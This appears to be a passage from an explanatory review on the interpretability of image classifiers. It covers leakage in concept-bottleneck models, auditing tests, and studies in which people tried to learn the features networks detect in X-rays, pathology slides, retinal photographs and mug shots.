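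The standard bottleneck, by contrast, has a leakage score about 30 times that of ECBM, but on the discovered concepts its accuracy did not change when its own answers replaced its scores. The scores evidently contained extra information that the second part was not using. Similarly, Skirzyński and colleagues could read the shape of an unfamiliar foot from CEM's concept representations with 99% accuracy, although CEM's label predictor made little use of that information. Leakage scores measure the information in the concept scores, whether or not the prediction depends on it.

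The same problem appeared with real photographs. A model that classified 25 bird species using automatically annotated concepts was 84.8% accurate, but correcting every concept reduced its accuracy to 44.5%. A model trained on human annotations was 39.6% accurate, rising to 70.6% when people's answers replaced its own. These bird results come from a single training run. On skin lesions, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% for a model using clinicians' annotations, but lowered it slightly, from 69.7% to 68.8%, for one using automatic annotations.

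### Readable units and familiar-looking examples

Attempts to make single units of a language model readable raise a similar worry. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, replaced a standard step in their models with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which makes the units in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

If two units have inputs of 4 and 1, their outputs are 3.81 and 0.05, so the larger value is mostly preserved and the smaller one falls almost to zero. This favours giving each feature its own unit over superposition. More units did respond to something people could name, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that the change had hidden other features more deeply. That is plausible given the formula, because an output of 0.05 looks like inactivity to a person studying the unit, but a later layer can multiply it by 20.

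Prototype networks are designed to explain their decisions by example. ProtoPNet, the best known, compares parts of a new picture with examples it has learned and classifies the picture by its similarity to them, so the explanation takes the form "this looks like that". In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) point out that the network measures similarity between its internal features, which need not match the similarity people see between pictures. They misled it with specially crafted noise and with the faint damage from JPEG compression. As with a concept bottleneck, people can easily follow the last step, but it relies on features that an ordinary network has learned.

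### How an auditor could tell

A classifier built to use human concepts is most likely to rely on hidden information when the listed concepts are not enough to determine the label and the classifier has access to more than their values. The extra information can come from graded scores, long lists of numbers or a direct path from the image. High accuracy from a weak set of concepts is therefore a warning sign that the classifier is using other information.

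Kalampalikis and colleagues turn that warning into a measure. They count as leakage any accuracy the model has beyond that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. For the two birds, this surplus is 50 points. They exempt models with a declared side channel, since these may legitimately do better than their concepts allow. The measure can miss a leak when the true concepts predict well. On the knee x-rays, the predictor with all ten true concepts had an error of 0.16 and the joint model 0.42, so there was no surplus. The leak became visible only when Margeloiu and colleagues retrained the model with single concepts, which tests a way of training rather than the particular model a hospital might use.

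Skirzyński and colleagues replaced a model's concept scores with its own rounded answers. This test works on a finished model and needs no concept annotations. In the two-bird example, it would lower accuracy from 100% to 50%. But rounding also discards genuine uncertainty, and the rounded values may be more extreme than those the second part learned from, so a drop does not prove that the model used hidden information. Entering the true concepts as well helps to interpret the drop. When the robot models had the right concepts, CEM's accuracy fell 16.4 points with its own answers but rose 18.0 with the true ones, so its named concepts clearly mattered. With machine-labelled concepts, both kinds of entry lowered its accuracy.

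An auditor could check for a bypass like ECBM's by holding every concept score fixed and swapping the image. If the predicted label changes, information other than the scores is affecting it. This test requires access to the model's internal connections, which an outside auditor may not have.

None of these checks covers the step from image to concept. An auditor could test that step by painting over the wing in a photograph and looking at the score for "black wings". If the score stays the same, the model is inferring the wing's colour from the rest of the picture, and a person who assumes the score is based on the wing itself will be mistaken.

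## Can people learn to recognise the features they missed?

An auditor can paint over a wing in an image to test whether a classifier relies on it, but can't do the same for a feature nobody has named. Calling a feature unrecognisable, though, only means that certain people couldn't recognise it when tested. They might learn to, and some features that look alien may just be ones that nobody has taught yet. Radiologists, for example, train for years to read shadows that untrained people can't interpret.

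The most useful evidence comes from classifiers that predicted something experts did not know could be found in a picture. In some of these cases people later learned what to look for, but in the best-known case, involving X-rays, researchers searched hard and found nothing they could teach.

### Race in chest X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. The paper relies on that belief and gives no measured accuracy for radiologists in its main text.

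The paper reports each result as an area under the curve (AUC). For the category "Black", for example, the AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient from another group. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

Each of the three chest X-ray collections had more than 220,000 images. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on patients from a different collection. For chest CT scans, it was 0.96, falling to 0.87 and 0.90 on two outside collections. For mammograms, it was 0.81.

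Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether features doctors already know about could explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density and age together with 0.61, and the diagnoses attached to the images with at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and build gave 0.65. A network trained on images with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. This could mean that disease contributes something, or just that the balanced training set was smaller.

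They also degraded the chest X-rays in various ways:

| Change to the images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Resolution reduced, but still at least 160 by 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| Brightest areas, such as bone, flattened | 0.94–0.96 |
| Noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Areas marked by a saliency map covered up | at least 0.67 |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 |

In the filter tests, keeping only broad shapes did little harm to the network's performance until the pictures were badly degraded. When a filter kept only fine detail, performance stayed high even after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. The signal was also spread across the image. When the team divided each image into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and the network usually did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. It did better than guessing even when the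 images were only 4 by 4 pixels.

In these results, the information about race is stable, but nobody has learned to recognise it. The results do not show that the networks are robust in the sense Ilyas and colleagues defined. For the filter tests, the team trained networks on filtered images, which shows that both the broad shapes and the fine detail contain information about race. A network trained on ordinary X-rays might use only one of these and fail when a filter removes it. The team did not test adversarial attacks, and a particular network that predicts race could be very easy to fool even if the information about race is very hard to remove from an X-ray.

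The finding also may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes a similar attempt with ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but predicted race less accurately, and poorly at other institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks were inferring race from characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. Gichoya and colleagues looked for such characteristics in chest X-rays and did not find enough to explain their results, but they acknowledge that a combination of known factors could be partly responsible.

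### How a hidden signal can do harm

Predicting race from an X-ray has no medical use. The danger is that a network trained for diagnosis might use the same information. Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients in each of two equally large groups, but doctors have missed half the cases in the second group. The training labels then show the disease in 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. If an image has no other clues, a network that can't tell the groups apart will estimate a risk of about 15%. A network that can will estimate 20% for the first group and 10% for the second. Standard training favours these estimates because they fit the labels better, so the network repeats the doctors' mistake.

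Deleting race from the patient's record would not help, because the network can infer it from the image. A radiologist checking the network's answers would have trouble noticing the problem, since the two X-rays might look alike. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that making a network blind to race may be impossible in medical imaging. They recommend recording patients' race in research datasets and comparing a network's errors across groups, which can reveal the harm even if nobody learns to see the feature.

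They cite earlier research in which chest X-ray networks wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. Their discussion suggests that diagnostic networks use race to produce such differences, but their evidence does not establish this. They showed that a network can be trained to detect race, but did not test whether a network trained to find pneumonia uses it.

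### Tumour cells beside fat

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, found a feature that people could learn to recognise. They trained a network to predict from microscope slides whether patients would die of colorectal cancer. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69 in two groups of new patients. Nine facts that doctors already record, such as the tumour's grade and the patient's age, accounted for only 18% of the variation in the network's scores.

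To find out what else the scores depended on, the team cut the slides into small patches. A second network, trained to judge whether ordinary photographs look alike, turned each patch into a list of numbers, and a standard program sorted 100,000 of these lists into 200 groups. The team then calculated what percentage of each patient's tumour patches belonged to each group. All 200 percentages accounted for 73% of the variation in the scores in one set of patients and 80% in the other. Ten selected percentages accounted for 57% and 61%.

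Pathologists looked at examples from these ten groups and described them in ordinary medical terms. Most of the descriptions concern how abnormal the tumour cells look and how they are arranged. But one group consists partly of out-of-focus patches, which Buckner would call an artefact because the blur comes from the scan and not the cancer. This group was linked to lower risk scores in the first set of patients, but the link was not statistically significant in the second.

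One group of patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest group. These patches showed small clumps of tumour cells next to fat. The percentage of such patches predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.66 in one set of patients and 0.68 in the other. This single feature achieved about 81% and 98% of the whole network's improvement over guessing (an AUC of 0.5). However, a program measured the feature in these tests, and Wulczyn and colleagues say further work has to show whether pathologists' own scoring of whole cases predicts survival.

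Two pathologists and three other researchers tried to learn to spot the pattern in single patches. They studied 50 examples, then practised on 50 more patches and got the answers afterwards. In the final test they judged 200 new patches, half of which belonged to the group. The pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the other three 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

These scores are high, but nobody took the test before the teaching, so we don't know how much the learners improved. All five learners had also co-written the paper. Pathologists could always see fat beside a tumour but had no reason to think it mattered, which is different from failing to see a change of two brightness steps.

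Pathologists also have their own definition for scoring contact between tumour and fat. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), including Wulczyn, studied the pathologists' feature and the network's together in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. A later meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, reports that the two features overlap substantially. This makes it more likely that the network's feature is a real property of the disease, though every study in the meta-analysis was retrospective.

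The measurement loses detail when people take it over. The computer's version shows higher risk when contact with fat is widespread than when it is limited to a small area, but pathologists currently record only whether contact is present. According to the meta-analysis, this is an advantage for routine work, because a yes-or-no score is simple and different pathologists can reproduce it.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

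In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. The result attracted a lot of interest among eye doctors, but Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated it. Their letter was a reply to Yamashita and colleagues, who had looked for cues that people could use for the same task.

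Later networks did somewhat worse. For *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 175,825 photographs. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives its accuracy as 86.5%, falling to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. The fovea, where vision is sharpest, was important to its predictions. The review also covers a network by Munk and colleagues, which had an AUC of 0.80 on the same kind of photograph. The optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was important to that network's predictions. Teams using these two results to teach people where to look would therefore have directed them to different places.

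A cue found this way may also have little to do with sex. If the men in a collection are older or sicker than the women, a network can use signs of age or disease, and people who learn from it will learn those signs. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, a study of whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women. They selected 2,967 photographs so that the two groups matched in age, ethnicity, severity of disease and other factors before they applied explanation methods to a network.

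Even a genuine cue that anyone can see may not help people much if, like each of the 10,000 weak inputs, it is useful mainly in combination with others. Suppose that some measurement, such as the width of a blood vessel, follows a bell curve in each sex, and that the two averages are half a standard deviation apart. If a network combines $n$ independent cues of this size, its best possible accuracy is

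$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5\sqrt{n}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. One cue gives 60%. Twenty cues give 87%, about the accuracy of Korot and colleagues' network on its own collection. A person could learn to see each of the twenty and still do badly, because nobody can add up twenty slight leanings by eye. The retina studies don't show that the signal has this form.

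### Faces and judges' decisions

The most careful attempt to teach people a signal found by a machine comes from economics. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. By law, those decisions should depend on the risk that a defendant poses. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict the judges' decisions from the defendant's mug shot alone. They stress that the network predicts these decisions rather than defendants' future behaviour, and they tentatively conclude that the judges are making errors.

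The network's AUC was 0.625. People did much worse when they looked at pairs of real mug shots, matched for gender, race and age, and guessed which defendant the judge had jailed. They learned the right answer after each of 50 pairs, and were right 51.4% of the time on the last 40. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the matching removed clues such as gender that the network could use. But in a regression, the network's prediction accounted for 3.3% of the variation in judges' decisions, while people's guesses accounted for 0.25%. Both percentages are small partly because judges' decisions are hard to predict from anything.

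People would not have learned what to look for from a saliency map. As a trial, Ludwig and Mullainathan made one for a network that estimates age, and it highlighted almost the entire face. A map also can't show which way a feature has to change. Even if it marked a cat's whiskers, people would not know whether longer or shorter whiskers make a picture look more like a dog.

The researchers made pairs of faces by changing a synthetic face step by step to raise the predicted chance of jail. When they changed the pixels freely, the result stopped looking like a face. They therefore used a generative adversarial network trained to produce realistic mug shots, and allowed only changes that it could generate. In one pair, the predicted chance of jail is 13% for one version of a man and 41% for the other.

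The researchers first tested the procedure on age, where they already knew the answer. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time without being told that the faces differed in age, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. Then 54 people saw 50 pairs of faces that differed in the predicted probability of jail, and were told the right answer after each pair. Their accuracy began close to chance and was 67% after 30 pairs.

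That is clear evidence that people learned to anticipate the network's predictions, but the 67% and the earlier 51.4% measure different things. The synthetic faces differ mainly in what affects the network's prediction, and the right answer is whatever the network predicts. Real faces also differ in many other ways, and the right answer for them depends on a judge's decision. The result therefore doesn't show how much better people would become at predicting judges' decisions.

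Nearly 40% of the participants described a difference in how well-groomed the person looked. Ludwig and Mullainathan then trained a new network on defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, made new pairs and showed them to 52 people. About 22% of the comments mentioned a wide or heavy face. Judges were less likely to jail people who looked well-groomed or had a wide or heavy face.

Ludwig and Mullainathan worried that people might read their own ideas into the pictures, as they do with ink blots. So they asked a separate group to rate real mug shots for each feature and checked whether the ratings matched the network's predictions. The table shows how much variation the ratings accounted for. "Known features" are demographic facts, impressions such as trustworthiness, and people's guesses about the judge.

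| Used to predict | Network's predictions | Judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming | 2.5% | 0.21% |
| Heavy face | 3.8% | 0.42% |
| Both | 6.0% | 0.61% |
| Both, plus known features | 27.3% | 2.18% |
| Network's prediction alone | – | 3.31% |
| Everything together | – | 3.87% |

The two new features account for 6% of the variation in the network's predictions. For judges' decisions, they explain about 18% as much as the network does. The second share is larger because some of the variation in the network's predictions is evidently unrelated to judges' decisions. Together, all the features people have named explain 2.18% of the variation in those decisions, and adding the network raises this to 3.87%. The gain is about half of what the network explains alone, so the named features still leave roughly half of its predictive power unexplained. The true share may be smaller because the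 ratings are noisy. For example, two people's grooming ratings of the same face had a correlation of only 0.14.

The ratings of how heavy each face looked also helped predict judges' decisions after Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for the network's prediction. Once people had a name for the feature, they could measure part of it that the network had missed.

Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 people with experience in court, all staff at a public defender's office or a legal aid society, what judges base these decisions on. Race was the only aspect of appearance they mentioned. Their guesses from pairs of mug shots predicted judges' decisions about as well as the network did on the same photographs. Combining the guesses with the network's predictions explained about twice as much as either did alone, so the two must have been based on mostly different information. These estimates are rough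 because they come from only 360 guesses. But ordinary participants had found almost no useful information in the same kind of picture, which shows that the result of comparing people with networks depends on which people take part.

### What the successes leave out

This evidence supports the view that, for at least some features, "unrecognisable" describes what people have learned so far. It tells us much less about how many features people could learn. Teams can publish a nameable pattern when they find one, but may have no paper if they study groups of patches and see nothing. Gichoya and colleagues could publish their failure to find the cue because predicting race was alarming in itself. We therefore can't estimate a success rate from the published cases.

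The methods also place a prior on the explanation by limiting in advance what kind of feature can turn up. Wulczyn and colleagues grouped patches with a network trained on visual similarity, so patches in a group tend to look alike to people too. Ludwig and Mullainathan allowed only changes that produce a realistic face, and they acknowledge that their method will probably miss anything the generator has not learned to draw. But these explanations come with an estimate of what they leave out, unlike most of the pictures that Ilyas and colleagues criticised. The 200 groups of patches leave between 20% and 27% of the variation in the network's scores unexplained.

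None of these studies tried to teach people the noise-like patterns that adversarial attacks produce. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention adversarial examples only in a footnote, as a problem that rarely occurs unless someone creates it on purpose. Keeping every face realistic would also tend to exclude such patterns. Success with fat cells and untidy hair is therefore weak evidence that people could learn the features in the relabelled training sets.

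A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could amplify the perturbations from those sets until people can see them, and use feedback to teach people which class each one indicates. They could then test people on new perturbations, first amplified and then at the original strength. If people succeeded only with the amplified ones, the obstacle would be eyesight rather than a deep difference in how people and networks classify images. If they failed with both after an afternoon's practice, that would prove little, since the networks learned from 50,000 images.
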